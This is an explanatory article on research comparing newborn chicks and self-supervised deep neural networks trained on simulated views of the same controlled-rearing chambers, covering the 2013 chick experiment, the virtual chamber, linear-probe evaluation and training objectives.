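# Newborn chicks and deep neural networks raised on the same visual input

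## Why newborn chicks are compared with neural networks

Since about 2020, Justin Wood, Samantha Wood and colleagues at Indiana University have compared how newborn chicks and deep neural networks learn to recognise objects. A deep neural network is a program with many layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. The researchers raise chicks from hatching in chambers that show a single virtual object. They rebuild those chambers in a video game engine and train networks on images recorded inside these "digital twins". The researchers then test both chicks and networks on view-invariant recognition, which means recognising an object from angles they have never seen, even though its image has changed greatly.

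Chicks can recognize objects after very little experience of them. In an experiment Wood published in 2013, chicks that had spent their first week with one rotating object could recognize it from new viewpoints in their second week. Other chicks raised with a single object could separate it from its background, or remember it after it had gone out of sight. Image-recognition networks usually train on far more visual data. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) described the models that transformed computer vision as having tens of millions of adjustable parameters and training on millions of images from a thousand categories of object. Networks are often criticized as "data hungry" because they seem to need far more experience than a brain does to reach the same skill. If this criticism is right, a network is a poor model of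 how vision develops in a young animal, even though it may predict how an adult brain responds to a picture.

### Why the charge of data hunger needs matched input

How well a learner performs depends on both its learning mechanism and its experience. If a network trained on photographs from the web does worse at some task than a chick raised in a white box, the network may have the weaker learning mechanism, the photographs may be worse material to learn from, or both may be true. The result doesn't show which. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore require that animal and machine learn from the same experience and take the same test, since a difference in either could produce a gap.

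A photograph collection holds a great many objects, mostly in unconnected snapshots. A chick raised in the white box with one object sees it from many distances and angles, and gets another image with every movement. The chick therefore sees very few objects but may see a large number of images. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 173 Justin Wood*, Wood called ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, "such a weird visual diet", because a network cannot pick up one of its objects and look at it from the other side. He also recalled that the complaint that networks need too much data was widespread, but that "nobody had actually tested it directly" by giving a machine a newborn animal's input.

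Some researchers trained networks on footage from head cameras worn by infants and toddlers, and the networks developed some of the object recognition that people have. But this footage only partly matches a child's visual experience, because the camera records only samples of it, and experimenters can't control what the child sees the rest of the time.

If a network fails when trained on the same visual input as a chick, a lack of suitable data no longer explains the failure, and the more likely cause is its learning mechanism (or its body, if it has one). If it succeeds, the rearing chamber provided enough data for a learner of that kind, and the claim that such networks need more data than chicks loses its support. Success would not show that the chick learns in the same way. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues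 (2024) acknowledge that they do not know how far the algorithms in their models and in the chicks are equivalent.

The question is interesting largely because of an older dispute between nativists and empiricists. Nativists think a newborn's experience is too sparse and noisy for it to learn to see from, so they expect the brain to have rich inborn structure. Empiricists think experience is orderly enough in space and time for learning to suffice. Both sides have relied a good deal on intuition about what a learner could extract from a newborn's view of the world, and training a network on such views is a way to test those intuitions.

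### Why chicks

Wood began with human infants but came to think that they could not settle the matter, because even a one-week-old could in principle have learned since birth whatever an experimenter finds. Controlled rearing avoids this problem by raising an animal from birth or hatching so that the experimenter decides everything it sees. Few animals can be raised this way. A newborn monkey, for example, needs its mother, and her face and hands would be among the first objects it saw. Chicks are suitable because they walk on their first day and need no parent. Wood told Brain Inspired that he had wanted to work with them since his first meeting with Elizabeth Spelke, one of his graduate advisers and a leading nativist.

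The eggs hatch in darkness. Experimenters wearing night-vision goggles carry each chick to its own chamber, which has plain white walls and two screens. They switch on the screens only after the chick is inside. Apart from its own body and the chamber's fittings, the object on the screens is the only one the chick will see.

Chicks are also easy to test because they imprint, meaning that they learn early in life to approach and stay near the first conspicuous object they see. That object is normally the hen, but in the chamber it can be a shape on a screen. Because chicks seek out the object unprompted, researchers don't need to reward them or train them to respond. They show the familiar object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other, and measure how long the chicks spend near each. Imprinting also has a critical period, after which chicks largely stop learning about the object.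 This period ends within the first week, so researchers can use that week for training and the second for testing.

Researchers had studied chicks this way for decades, but the measurements were noisy. Wood says he spent roughly the first five years of his career automating the procedure, until cameras and tracking software could follow each chick around the clock and collect hundreds of test trials from it. This precision matters more when comparing chicks with machines than in an ordinary psychology experiment. If individual chicks' scores were spread across the whole range, even a network that guessed would match one of them, so a match would be meaningless.

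It is less certain whether a chick can stand in for a human infant. The cells that process sensory input form clusters in bird brains and layers in mammal brains, but Pandey and colleagues cite research that finds similar cell types, connections and gene expression in both. They conclude that chicks can inform the study of human vision. This conclusion relies on those similarities, but the chick results can be accepted without it. The comparison directly tests whether a given network can learn what a chick learns.

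Controlled rearing is also limited because it only controls what the chick sees after hatching. Before any light reaches the developing retina, bursts of spontaneous activity called retinal waves sweep across it and help to shape the visual system. A newly hatched chick has therefore already had a kind of training that a freshly initialised network has not.

### The networks

The most important part of a network here is the encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. The list has 512 entries in most of the models compared with chicks. Recognising an object from new angles is easy if the encoder produces similar lists for different views of the same object and dissimilar lists for views of different objects. Raw pixels do not have this property. Turning either of Wood's two objects, which he took from an earlier study of rats, can change the image more than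 swapping it for the other does.

The researchers train such encoders with self-supervised learning because no one labels what a chick sees. Supervised learning, the method behind most of the famous successes in image recognition, requires a person to label every training image. Self-supervised learning instead uses raw images and a goal computed from the images themselves. One such goal is to compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct the image from it. Another is to produce similar representations for two altered copies of the same image. According to Wood, his laboratory had data from chicks well before unsupervised algorithms became good enough to compare with the chicks, around 2020.

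The comparisons mainly use two network designs. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small local filters across the whole image in each layer, and later layers respond to larger regions. Its designers based it on recordings of cells in the visual cortex of animals. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. In the chick studies, an image of 64 by 64 pixels becomes 64 patches of 8 by 8. Each patch has a position code, but the codes start out random, so before training the network has no information about which patches are neighbours.

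CNNs and ViTs differ in inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others before it sees any data. A CNN has a strong bias towards local patterns that can appear anywhere in an image. Real images are full of such patterns, so the bias lets a CNN generalise from small datasets. A ViT has little built-in spatial structure of this kind, and most researchers consider that it needs more data than a CNN. This difference also matters to the older dispute, because a nativist can object that the designers of a successful CNN built part of the answer into it. The objection is much weaker against a successful ViT, although people still chose the ViT's learning goal.

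### The line of work since 2020

Wood, Lee and colleagues (2020) set out the programme in a two-page conference paper, *Reverse engineering the origins of visual intelligence*. They named three obstacles to comparing networks with newborns: most measurements of newborns are noisy, most newborns grow up in uncontrolled surroundings, and animals have bodies and choose their own input. Automated rearing of chicks would address the first two. For the third, they proposed artificial chicks, which are networks placed in virtual bodies and raised in virtual chambers. They also claimed that artificial chicks driven by curiosity had already developed object recognition and imprinting, but gave no figures.

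Two papers on CNNs followed in 2021. In June, *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Pak and Wood, 2021) used the representations in trained networks to predict which object the chicks would choose. Networks trained without labels predicted the choices about as well as networks trained with them. The authors acknowledge that this did not test whether CNNs need more data than chicks, because the networks had trained on both objects from all twelve test viewpoints, while each chick had grown up with one object from one viewpoint. In December, Lee and colleagues removed that advantage by training each network on a single object turning through a single 60-degree arc. The networks still learned to recognise objects from new angles about as well as the chicks, and the authors concluded that CNNs do not need more data than chicks. However, they tested the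 networks by fitting a simple classifier, with labels, to each network's representation, and the chicks had no such labelled training.

In December 2023, Pandey, Wood and Wood tested whether the result depended on the convolutional design by training ViTs on the same simulated views (*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*). The ViTs also solved the task, though they scored somewhat lower than the CNNs. In a December 2024 article in *PLOS Computational Biology*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues brought the CNN and ViT experiments together. They added networks trained on video from everyday human surroundings and compared the pattern of errors across viewpoints in chicks and networks. They also introduced the term "space-time fitter" for a generic learner that adapts to how views follow one another in space and time.

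In all of these experiments, the networks learned passively from images gathered by a scripted or randomly moving agent. The embodied benchmarks return to the third obstacle of 2020. The first, which Pak and colleagues published in June 2023, placed learning agents in the virtual chamber and let them move about for themselves. These agents did much worse. Some learned to seek out the object, but most did not, and very few recognised it from new angles, as nearly all the chicks did. So far, then, the favourable result on data hunger applies only to networks that receive a ready-made stream of images.

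In the latest work, *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained ViTs on simulations of the retinal waves that occur before hatching, using a simulator's settings for chicks. Afterwards, the early layers responded to the orientation of lines, and the later layers grouped objects by shape more than by colour. According to the paper, newborn visual systems do the same.

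Nearly all of this work comes from one laboratory. Everyone who wrote the papers above was at Indiana University, and Wood's group collected the chick data, built the virtual chambers and trained the networks. The comparisons of object recognition also rely on a single 2013 experiment with 35 chicks and four rearing conditions. When a CNN paper and a ViT paper report the same result, they show that two kinds of network can do what the same few chicks did, which is weaker evidence than an independent replication with other chicks and other objects. The group lists its reliance on one animal study as a limitation. It has released the virtual chambers as public benchmarks, and Wood has said he hopes that nativists and empiricists elsewhere will put their own models into the artificial chicks.

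## The chick experiment that sets the standard

For *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*, Wood (2013) raised 35 chicks with a single object and tested them on new views of it. The researchers judge every network against those chicks.

### The first week

Each chick lived alone in a white plastic chamber 66 cm long, 42 cm wide and 69 cm high, with monitors for its two end walls. Transparent troughs in the wire mesh floor held food and water. Wood and Wood (2015) explain in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* that chicks in these chambers eat grain because a heap of grain does not keep a fixed shape, so it does not give them a second object to learn from.

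For the first week, one virtual object, 8 cm by 7 cm, hung just above floor level against a plain white background. It swung back and forth through a 60-degree arc every six seconds. It appeared on one monitor at a time and switched to the monitor at the opposite end every two hours, after a minute of darkness. The animation contained only 72 different images, so any further variety in what a chick saw came from its own movements.

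Half the chicks grew up with object A and half with object B, and each chick's tests used the other object as the unfamiliar one. This controls for the possibility that chicks might like one shape more than the other. If they all preferred A, those raised with A would score well and those raised with B badly, so the two groups together would average about 50%. Wood also used two viewpoint ranges for each object, one of them a front view, which makes four rearing conditions. Lee and colleagues divide the same data into six experimental conditions, three for each object, presumably because some of Wood's experiments shared rearing conditions and differed only in the tests.

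### A trial every hour

To make the test animations, Wood rotated each object 360 degrees about a vertical axis, a horizontal axis and two diagonal axes. He divided each rotation into quarters and trimmed 15 degrees from both ends of every quarter, which left 16 arcs of 60 degrees. All the rotations began from the same position, so four of the arcs partly repeated others, and he removed them. The remaining 12 are the viewpoint ranges that the network studies use. Each chick had grown up with one of them, and the other 11 were new to it.

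In the second week, each chick had one 20-minute trial every hour, with the imprinted object on one monitor and the unfamiliar object on the other. For the remaining 40 minutes of the hour, one monitor showed the first week's animation and the other stayed blank. Each chick had 168 trials, 14 for each viewpoint range, with the ranges in random order within blocks.

A camera and tracking software recorded how long the chick spent in a zone beside each monitor. In the 2015 study, which used chambers of the same size, each zone was 22 cm deep, so time in the middle third of the chamber counted for neither object. The researchers then calculated a preference score for each trial:

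preference score = time near imprinted object ÷ (time near imprinted object + time near unfamiliar object)

A trial was correct if this score was above 50% and incorrect if it was below. A chick's overall result is its percentage of correct trials, and a chick that wandered at random would get about half of them right. Because the result counts trials rather than time, a chick that spent 51% of its time with the imprinted object on every trial would get 100%.

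The tracking software in these chambers records a chick's position nine times a second. Wood and Wood point out that automation also removes experimenter bias, which can enter when a person codes the behaviour, presents the objects or decides which birds to leave out. Running many trials lets researchers tell whether an individual chick recognises the object even if its preference is weak. With ten trials, a chick must choose correctly in at least nine for the result to be better than chance at the conventional 5% level. With 168 trials, 96 correct choices, or 57%, are enough. These thresholds assume that the trials are independent, which trials from one bird may not quite be.

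### How well the chicks did

The chicks recognised their object from the familiar viewpoint range and from the 11 new ranges. Pandey and colleagues plot the chicks' average as a horizontal line on their graphs of network performance, so a network that reaches the line does as well as the chicks.

The 2015 study gives a lower limit for where the line should be. Wood and Wood ran a harder version of the experiment with ten new chicks and the same two objects. In their first week, these chicks saw only three images of an object, 15 degrees apart and changing once a second, so that the object jerked through a 30-degree range. They chose correctly in 59% of trials. Chicks in the first of Wood's 2013 experiments did better, so their average was above 59%, though the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05).

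Most, but not all, of the 2013 chicks succeeded individually. In the harder version, six of the ten chicks scored above chance, and only five did when Wood and Wood excluded trials with the familiar view. Yet all ten had imprinted. During the rest periods, when the alternative was a blank screen, they favoured the object 88% of the time. A group average can therefore combine chicks that recognise the object well with chicks that do not recognise it from new angles. A network that matches the average may not resemble any individual chick.

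The chicks tended to find the same viewpoint ranges hard. Pandey and colleagues randomly split the 35 chicks into two halves 100 times and correlated the halves' scores across the 12 ranges. The correlation, corrected for the smaller size of each half, averaged 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. Lee and colleagues instead divided the responses to each pair of test animations and got 0.75. These figures limit how closely any model could match the pattern, since no model can predict the noise in it. They apply only to the group. A single chick's score for one viewpoint range comes from just 14 trials, which is too few to say much about that chick.

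The 2015 study also examined what makes an object harder to recognize from some views than others. It used 27 viewpoint ranges, with the object turned up to 60 degrees sideways and tilted up to 60 degrees up or down. Human adults usually do worse the further an object has turned from the view they know. The chicks' scores did not fall as the tilt increased, but this check compared average scores at only a few tilt angles and could have missed a modest effect. The chicks did worse when the tilt hid more of the object, and their scores rose with the number of its pixels visible on the screen (r = 0.41).

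### When two views differ more than two objects

If a new view of an object looked much like the old one, a chick could recognise it just by matching raw images, so Wood compared the animations pixel by pixel. The within-object difference is how much the test animation of the imprinted object differs from the animation the chick grew up with, and the between-object difference is how much the unfamiliar object's animation differs from that same animation. If the within-object difference is larger, a chick that matched raw images would walk to the wrong screen. Pandey and colleagues treat doing well in such cases as a reasonable working definition of invariant recognition, and they report that the 2013 chicks did.

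In 2015, Wood and Wood measured how often the imprinted object would be the closer match on pixel brightness alone. They took the difference in brightness at each pixel and averaged it over all pairs of images from the two animations. The imprinted object was closer in only 11 of 54 cases (27 viewpoint ranges for each of two objects), or 20%. They then repeated the comparison with filters that respond to edges of particular sizes and orientations, as cells do in V1, the first visual area of the mammalian cortex. With these filters, the imprinted object was closer in 15 cases, or 28%. The chicks, as a group, preferred it in 35, or 65%. Both simple rules did so badly because Wood and Wood always showed the unfamiliar object from the same front angle as the training animation, which made it look as familiar as possible.

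A chick could have been right 80% of the time in this test by avoiding whatever looked most like what it saw in its first week. To check whether the chicks were doing this, Wood and Wood looked at the trials in which the imprinted object appeared exactly as it had in training. Chicks that sought novelty should have avoided the object, but these chicks spent about 68% of their time with it.

Beating these rules still excludes only crude explanations. Shifting an object sideways changes many pixels, so almost any useful visual system would do better than comparing raw images. The result shows that the chicks used something more tolerant than pixels or simple edge filters, but not how much more tolerant.

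### What a preference can and cannot reveal

A chick that goes to the right object trial after trial must be able to tell the two apart, but a chick may also recognise an object and not approach it. It may be eating, for instance, since the food and water are on one side of the chamber, or it may be inspecting the unfamiliar object. Even when the imprinted object appeared in exactly the view they knew, the chicks in the 2015 study spent about a third of their time beside the other one. Some of the errors at new angles therefore probably have nothing to do with vision, and the chicks' scores probably understate what their visual systems can do. Hunger and curiosity don't affect a classifier that reads a network's representation, so a chick and a network with the same score may not see equally well.

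Chicks also do not always prefer the familiar object. Their preference can depend on their strain, their sex and the stage of imprinting, and Wood did not know the sex of his chicks. A chick that consistently preferred novelty would stand out because it would score well below 50%, but one whose preference changed from trial to trial would look as if it could not tell the objects apart.

For this reason, failures are harder to interpret than successes. Samantha Wood and colleagues (2019) used the automated method to test whether newborn chicks learn how likely one shape is to follow another in a sequence. None of the chicks showed any sign of learning this, although they gave strong evidence of having learned the individual shapes. Each bird completed many trials, so the experiment probably didn't miss a steady preference. But the chicks could have learned the sequence without acting on it.

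The chicks might also have learned during the tests, since they saw the unfamiliar object for 20 minutes of every hour. Wood tested them only after the critical period for imprinting had closed, which should have limited such learning. The 2015 results support the idea that it was limited, because the chicks did as well on the first day of testing as on the seventh.

It is unclear what the chicks that succeeded had recognised. They could not easily have relied on colour or size, which were similar in the two objects, or on overall brightness, which other experiments had ruled out, but they could have relied on one distinctive part. Adult rats that learned to distinguish the same two objects used features smaller than the whole object, and did worse when researchers covered those features. If chicks do the same, that would explain why they had trouble with views that hid more of the object.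 Outlines alone do not seem to be enough, since chicks raised with only line drawings performed at chance in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*.

Pandey and colleagues accept that chicks may be recognising parts of the object or flat patterns in the image, and that their success does not imply a three-dimensional model of the whole object. They still count it as invariant recognition, because the chick has to recognise the part or pattern despite large changes in how the object looks. This seems fair as long as "view-invariant" describes only what the chick can do and makes no claim about what it has stored.

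### Wood's original conclusion

Wood concluded in 2013 that a newborn's brain has "powerful, robust, and invariant object recognition machinery" built in. The chicks had seen only one object, rotating through a sixth of a full turn, yet they could recognise it from 11 new viewpoint ranges. Since they had never seen how any other object changes as it rotates, it was natural to think that they were born with the ability to recognise objects despite such changes.

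This argument assumes that a week in the chamber provides too little information for a learner to acquire the ability from scratch. The experiment did not test this assumption. The chicks were already a week old at their first trial, and one object can supply a great many views in a week. Wood revised his conclusion after he and his colleagues trained networks on simulations of those views.

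## Simulating what the chicks saw and giving networks the same test

Wood's cameras recorded each chick's position but not what it saw, so Pandey and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chamber and moved a virtual agent through it to collect images that would give networks a chick's visual experience. They also needed a different test, because an image-recognition network cannot approach a screen as a chick can.

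### The virtual chamber and its camera

The researchers built a virtual version of the chamber in Unity, a video game engine. It has the same proportions and white walls as the real one, with a display wall at each end in place of the 19-inch monitors. These walls play the animations that Wood showed his chicks.

In both chambers the object is a moving picture on a flat surface. A chick that walks to one side of the screen sees a narrower picture, but it doesn't see the side of the object. Moving around changes the image's size, position and slant, but only the animation can reveal a new part of the object. The 11 new viewpoint ranges therefore stay new to both the chick and the agent, however much they explore.

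The agent has a forward-facing camera on its head and repeats a fixed cycle. It picks a random spot in the chamber and walks there at a steady speed, keeping the camera centred on the object. It then turns its head 30 degrees left, right, up and down, and tilts it 30 degrees towards each shoulder. These six movements come in random order and take about 9.5 seconds.

In their 2023 paper on transformers, Pandey and colleagues report that the camera took ten colour images a second. At that rate, each stop would produce about 95 images, while the object on the screen completes about one and a half of its six-second swings. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels.

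Pandey and colleagues collected 80,000 images for each of the four rearing conditions, although some experiments used only 10,000. Because the food and water made the real chambers asymmetrical, they collected half of the images with the object on the left wall and half with it on the right. Each network trained on images from a single condition, just as each chick lived in only one. The researchers trained 12 copies of each kind of network, three per condition, with different random starting weights.

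The 2021 experiments used a simpler camera routine. Lee and colleagues' agent moved forwards, backwards, left and right at random and could not turn its head separately from its body. A program then deleted every image that did not contain the object. Both routines give a network many more views of the object than an agent would collect by wandering.

### How close the images are to a chick's view

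Pandey and colleagues describe the simulation as having "near photorealistic accuracy". This describes how a single image looks, but a training set also has to contain the right mixture of images. For the mixture, they claim only that they covered the range of views a chick could have had, and they say they did not simulate any particular bird's experience. The experiment can therefore show what a network can learn from the chamber, but not what it would learn from one chick's actual week there.

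The script that aims the camera probably helps the network most, because it keeps the agent looking at the object throughout every walk. A chick has to find the object for itself, and it also sleeps, eats and faces blank walls. Imprinting keeps the chick close to the object, but it may still be looking elsewhere. The constant view is especially useful to networks that learn from the order of images, because successive images show the same object changing gradually. The agents that Pak and colleagues left to move for themselves had no such script, but they also learned by a different method, so the lack of a script may explain only part of their poor results.

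The random choice of spots may also help. Chicks spend most of their time near the object, so they mostly see it large, whereas the agent sees it from all over the chamber. Some networks also train on altered copies of the images. Lee and colleagues randomly cropped images, changed their colours and flipped them into mirror images, which no chick ever saw. They acknowledge that this increases the effective number of training images. The networks that learn from successive images train without altered copies, so they lack this advantage.

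Other differences handicap the network, including the coarseness of its images. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), which reports another experiment in chambers of the same size, gives the monitors' resolution as 1440 by 900 pixels. An object 8 cm wide spans about 280 pixels on such a monitor, but the network's whole image is only 64 pixels wide. If the camera had a 60-degree field of view, for example, the object would be about 30 pixels wide from a distance of 15 cm and only about seven from 60 cm. Much of the detail that distinguishes the two objects would disappear at the far end of the chamber. The group's 2023 transformer study included a control with finer images, 224 pixels wide.

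The camera is also a poor copy of a chick's eyes. A chick has eyes on the sides of its head, so each sees a different part of the chamber and their views overlap only in front. A single forward-facing camera lacks both the wide view and the depth information from the overlap. The wide view lets a chick keep the object in sight without aiming at it precisely, so the camera script may be less of an advantage than it seems.

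Chicks and networks also receive colour differently. Birds have four types of cone, the cells that respond to colour, while people have three. Monitors mix red, green and blue light to suit the human eye. The network receives the red, green and blue values directly, while a chick's eye turns the same light into different signals. This probably matters little here, because the two objects had similar colours. The difference in field of view could matter more. Pandey and colleagues do not mention eyes among their study's limitations.

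A chick can see its own wings and feet, but the agent's body is invisible to its camera. By watching its wings and feet move and change shape, a chick may learn something about how solid things look as they turn, and the network has no equivalent. Lee and colleagues point out that a chick can also move its body in more ways than their agent could, which gives it more varied views of the object. These networks also started without the visual activity that occurs before hatching, which Pandey and colleagues simulated only in later work.

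Nobody has measured most of these advantages and handicaps, so they cannot be added up. If a network fails, coarse images or the missing eye might have contributed to the failure, as well as its learning mechanism. Those handicaps cannot explain a success, and the main doubt would then be whether the script did something that a chick has to do for itself. To remove that doubt, Pandey and colleagues suggest making the virtual camera follow the recorded head movements of a real chick. The network would then receive views from the places and directions that the chick chose, including views of nothing useful.

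### Turning a representation into an answer

A chick answers by walking towards one of the screens. A trained encoder only turns each image into 512 numbers, so the researchers use a linear probe to turn those numbers into a choice between object A and object B. The probe is a simple classifier that they train with labels after the encoder has finished training.

They begin by discarding any layers that served only the training goal, such as the part of an autoencoder that rebuilds the image. They then freeze the encoder, so that no later training can change its weights. The agent goes back into the chamber while the display walls show the test animations, and it collects images of both objects from all 12 viewpoint ranges. The encoder turns each image into its 512 numbers, z₁ to z₅₁₂, and the probe calculates a weighted sum:

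score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂ + b

A score above zero counts as one object and a score below zero as the other. Training adjusts the weights w₁ to w₅₁₂ and the constant b until the answers match the labels as closely as possible. The encoder represents each image as a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the probe divides that space with a flat boundary. The probe does well if most images of A lie on one side and most images of B on the other. Because the boundary cannot bend, the probe does badly if the encoder has mixed the images of the two objects together.

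A network's score is the percentage of images that the probe classifies correctly, which is not quite comparable to a chick's score. Wood scored a chick once per 20-minute trial, after it had been able to look at both objects many times, whereas the probe has to classify each image by itself. If a network classified 70% of single images correctly and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 100 images would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The errors are not independent, because images from the same viewpoint range look alike and a network that gets one wrong tends to get similar ones wrong too. Still, a chick has more information in each trial than a network has in each image. Hunger and curiosity can also lower a chick's score but not a network's. For these reasons, a network's score is easier to interpret when compared with chance, or with the same network's score before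 training, than with the chicks' scores.

### Training the probe on eleven viewpoint ranges or on one

The researchers always test the probe on viewpoint ranges that it did not train on, and they do this in two ways.

In the eleven-range split, the researchers train the probe on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges and test it on the remaining one. They do this 12 times, leaving out a different range each time, and average the results. With this split, the CNNs in Pandey and colleagues' first experiment scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, depending on the learning algorithm. Lee and colleagues report that the chicks scored 79% on the familiar view and 69% on new ones.

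In the single-range split, the researchers train the probe on labelled images of both objects from one viewpoint range and test it on the other 11. This is a much harder test of generalisation, and it is closer to the chick's situation, since the chick had seen only one range before its tests. Every algorithm scored lower than with the eleven-range split, but all stayed well above chance.

Even in the single-range split, the encoder and the probe can train on different ranges. Pandey and colleagues describe training the probe on each of the 12 ranges in turn, so in most runs its range would have differed from the encoder's. In the 2023 transformer study, the probe was trained on the same range as its encoder, which is a better match for the chicks.

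The choice of split can change how a network compares with the chicks. In 2021, Lee and colleagues trained probes on ten ranges, two ranges or one. With ten, all the networks that had been trained without labels did at least as well as the chicks. With two or one, they reported comparable performance only for the contrastive networks, which learn by matching altered copies of an image, and not for the autoencoders. However, probes trained on fewer ranges also had fewer labelled images, about 20,000 for ten ranges and 2,000 for one, which may explain some of the decline. Pandey and colleagues corrected this in 2024 by training every probe on 11,000 images, regardless of the split.

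The correction makes the comparison between splits cleaner, but it also shows how much labelled training the probe receives. Most of the CNNs in the first experiment trained on 10,000 unlabelled images, and the probe on top of each one then trained on 11,000 labelled images.

### Whether the labelled probe is a fair test

Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that the chicks had no labels, but they defend the probe as a measuring instrument. Because the encoder is frozen, the labels cannot improve its representation, and the probe only measures where the encoder has already placed images relative to each other. Neuroscientists use linear classifiers in the same way to find out what information a group of neurons carries, and they generally treat information as explicitly represented if a linear classifier can read it. Pandey and colleagues add that a real neuron downstream could do much the same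 calculation by weighting its inputs, adding them up and firing if the total passed a threshold.

The objection is that the probe still learns something no chick could have learned in its first week. It trains on labeled examples of both objects, whereas the chick had seen only one. The labels do not change the encoder, but the probe learns from them which parts of the representation to use.

For example, suppose an encoder produces only two numbers for each image: a viewpoint number, which runs from 0 to 10 as the object turns, and an identity number, which is 0 for object A and 1 for object B. A learner is raised with A, seen from an angle that the encoder turns into (2, 0). In the test, A appears from a new angle as (8, 0), and B appears from the familiar angle as (2, 1). The new view of A is six units from the familiar one, while B is only one unit away, so a learner that relies on overall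 similarity will choose B. A probe trained with labels will learn to ignore the viewpoint number, because only the identity number separates the objects, and will classify both images correctly.

The encoder is the same in both cases and already contained the information about identity. The authors' defence is correct in that the probe did not add this information. But the probe's success does not show that a learner who had seen only object A could have found it.

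The single-range split answers part of the objection. A probe trained on A and B from one viewpoint range learns to tell them apart in that range, but the difference it uses may not hold in the other 11. If it does hold, the encoder must represent the objects in a way that is at least partly consistent across views. The eleven-range split is less informative, because training can find a combination of features that works across many angles. In both splits, the probe still trains with labels and on two objects.

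Pandey and colleagues also fitted probes to untrained CNNs. The largest of these, with 34 layers, scored 76.1%, which is higher than the chicks' score for new views. This score came entirely from the structure of the network and the labelled training of the probe, so a trained network that only matches the chicks' score has not necessarily learned anything useful from the chamber. A network's improvement with training is better evidence of learning. Most of the networks did improve, the smaller ones by a great deal.

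The laboratory's own definition of the chicks' task also differs from the probe's task. In their June 2021 paper, Lee and colleagues defined the chicks' task as deciding which of two test images belongs with a set of examples from a single category, and stated explicitly that the learner receives no examples of the other category beforehand.

They also tried a readout that fits this definition better. One version averages the representations of the familiar images to make a prototype, c, and measures how far each test image, y, is from it:

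D(y, c) = σ₁(y₁ − c₁)² + σ₂(y₂ − c₂)² + … + σ₅₁₂(y₅₁₂ − c₅₁₂)²

Each weight σ determines how much one of the 512 numbers counts. The similarity of the image to the prototype, Sim(y), is e raised to the power −D, so it falls as the distance grows. The probability of choosing the imprinted object is then:

p = Sim(imprinted)^γ ÷ [Sim(imprinted)^γ + Sim(unfamiliar)^γ]

The exponent γ determines how strongly the choice depends on the difference in similarity. If the two images are equally similar to the prototype, p is one half.

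This readout makes its prototype from the imprinted object alone, but Lee and colleagues fitted its weights to the chicks' choices, which they wanted to predict. The chicks mostly chose correctly, so the fitting could have supplied much of the information that labels would have. In the invented example, the fitting could have given the identity number a large weight and the viewpoint number a weight near zero, as the probe did.

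Researchers can also compare representations without fitting any weights. *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models* (2025) does this for habituation experiments, in which a child sees the same thing repeatedly before the test. It compares the representations of the habituation images with those of the test images using cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A network passes such a test only if training has already made its representations of different views of an object similar, so the test is closer to what a chick has to do.

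A chick does have some guidance. Imprinting in effect labels everything on the screen in the first week as the object to approach, and the chick presumably hatches with some way of using what it sees to decide where to go. The probe stands in for this part of the brain, which the networks lack. But a chick cannot have a readout already adjusted to an object it has never seen. Pandey and colleagues later replaced the probe with a readout trained only on images of the imprinted object, without labels, and most of the networks they tested still favoured that object.

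## What the networks are trained to do: single images or sequences in time

Self-supervised learning needs a goal, or objective, that a program can calculate from the images alone. In their 2023 and 2024 papers, Pandey and colleagues tried eight such objectives. Six treat each image separately, and two use the order in which the images arrive.

Training repeats the same steps under every objective. The network processes a batch of images, and a formula uses its output to compute the loss, a number that shrinks as the output gets closer to the goal. A training program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch. The objectives differ in what the formula compares.

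### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder is trained to reproduce the image it receives. At 64 by 64 pixels and three colours, each image consists of 12,288 numbers, which the encoder compresses to 512. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from those 512 numbers. The loss measures how far the rebuilt pixels are from the originals, and training adjusts both networks to reduce it. Because 512 numbers cannot store every pixel separately, the encoder has to use regularities in the images, such as the mostly white chamber.

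In a variational autoencoder, the encoder maps each image to a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, and the decoder reconstructs the image from a code drawn at random from that distribution. Part of the loss usually keeps these distributions close to a standard bell curve. Because an image's code varies from draw to draw, nearby codes have to represent similar images.

### Matching altered copies

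SimCLR learns by comparing images, without reconstructing them. It makes two altered copies of each image, for example by blurring them or changing their colours, and the encoder turns each copy into a list of numbers. The loss falls as the two lists become more like each other and less like the lists for the other images in the batch, which are called negatives. Without negatives, the encoder could match every pair perfectly by producing the same list for every image, a failure known as collapse.

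BYOL does not use negatives. It uses two networks, called online and target, and gives each a different altered copy of the same image. The online network predicts the target network's list. Training adjusts only the online network's weights, and the target's weights slowly follow them. The loss does not rule out collapse, but in practice this arrangement usually prevents it.

Barlow Twins passes two versions of each image through twin encoders, which each turn an image into a list of numbers. Training encourages each entry in the list to vary across the batch in the same way for both versions, and discourages different entries from duplicating each other. An encoder that produced the same list for every image would fail because its entries would not vary. Pandey and colleagues list image alterations as "NA" for Barlow Twins, although the method needs two versions of each image, so it is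 unclear what the two encoders received.

For their first experiment, Pandey and colleagues trained an 18-layer CNN called ResNet-18 with each of these five objectives. Each network went through its 10,000 images 100 times. With the eleven-range split, the variational autoencoder scored lowest, at 68.5%, and SimCLR highest, at 82.6%. All five objectives worked in all four rearing conditions.

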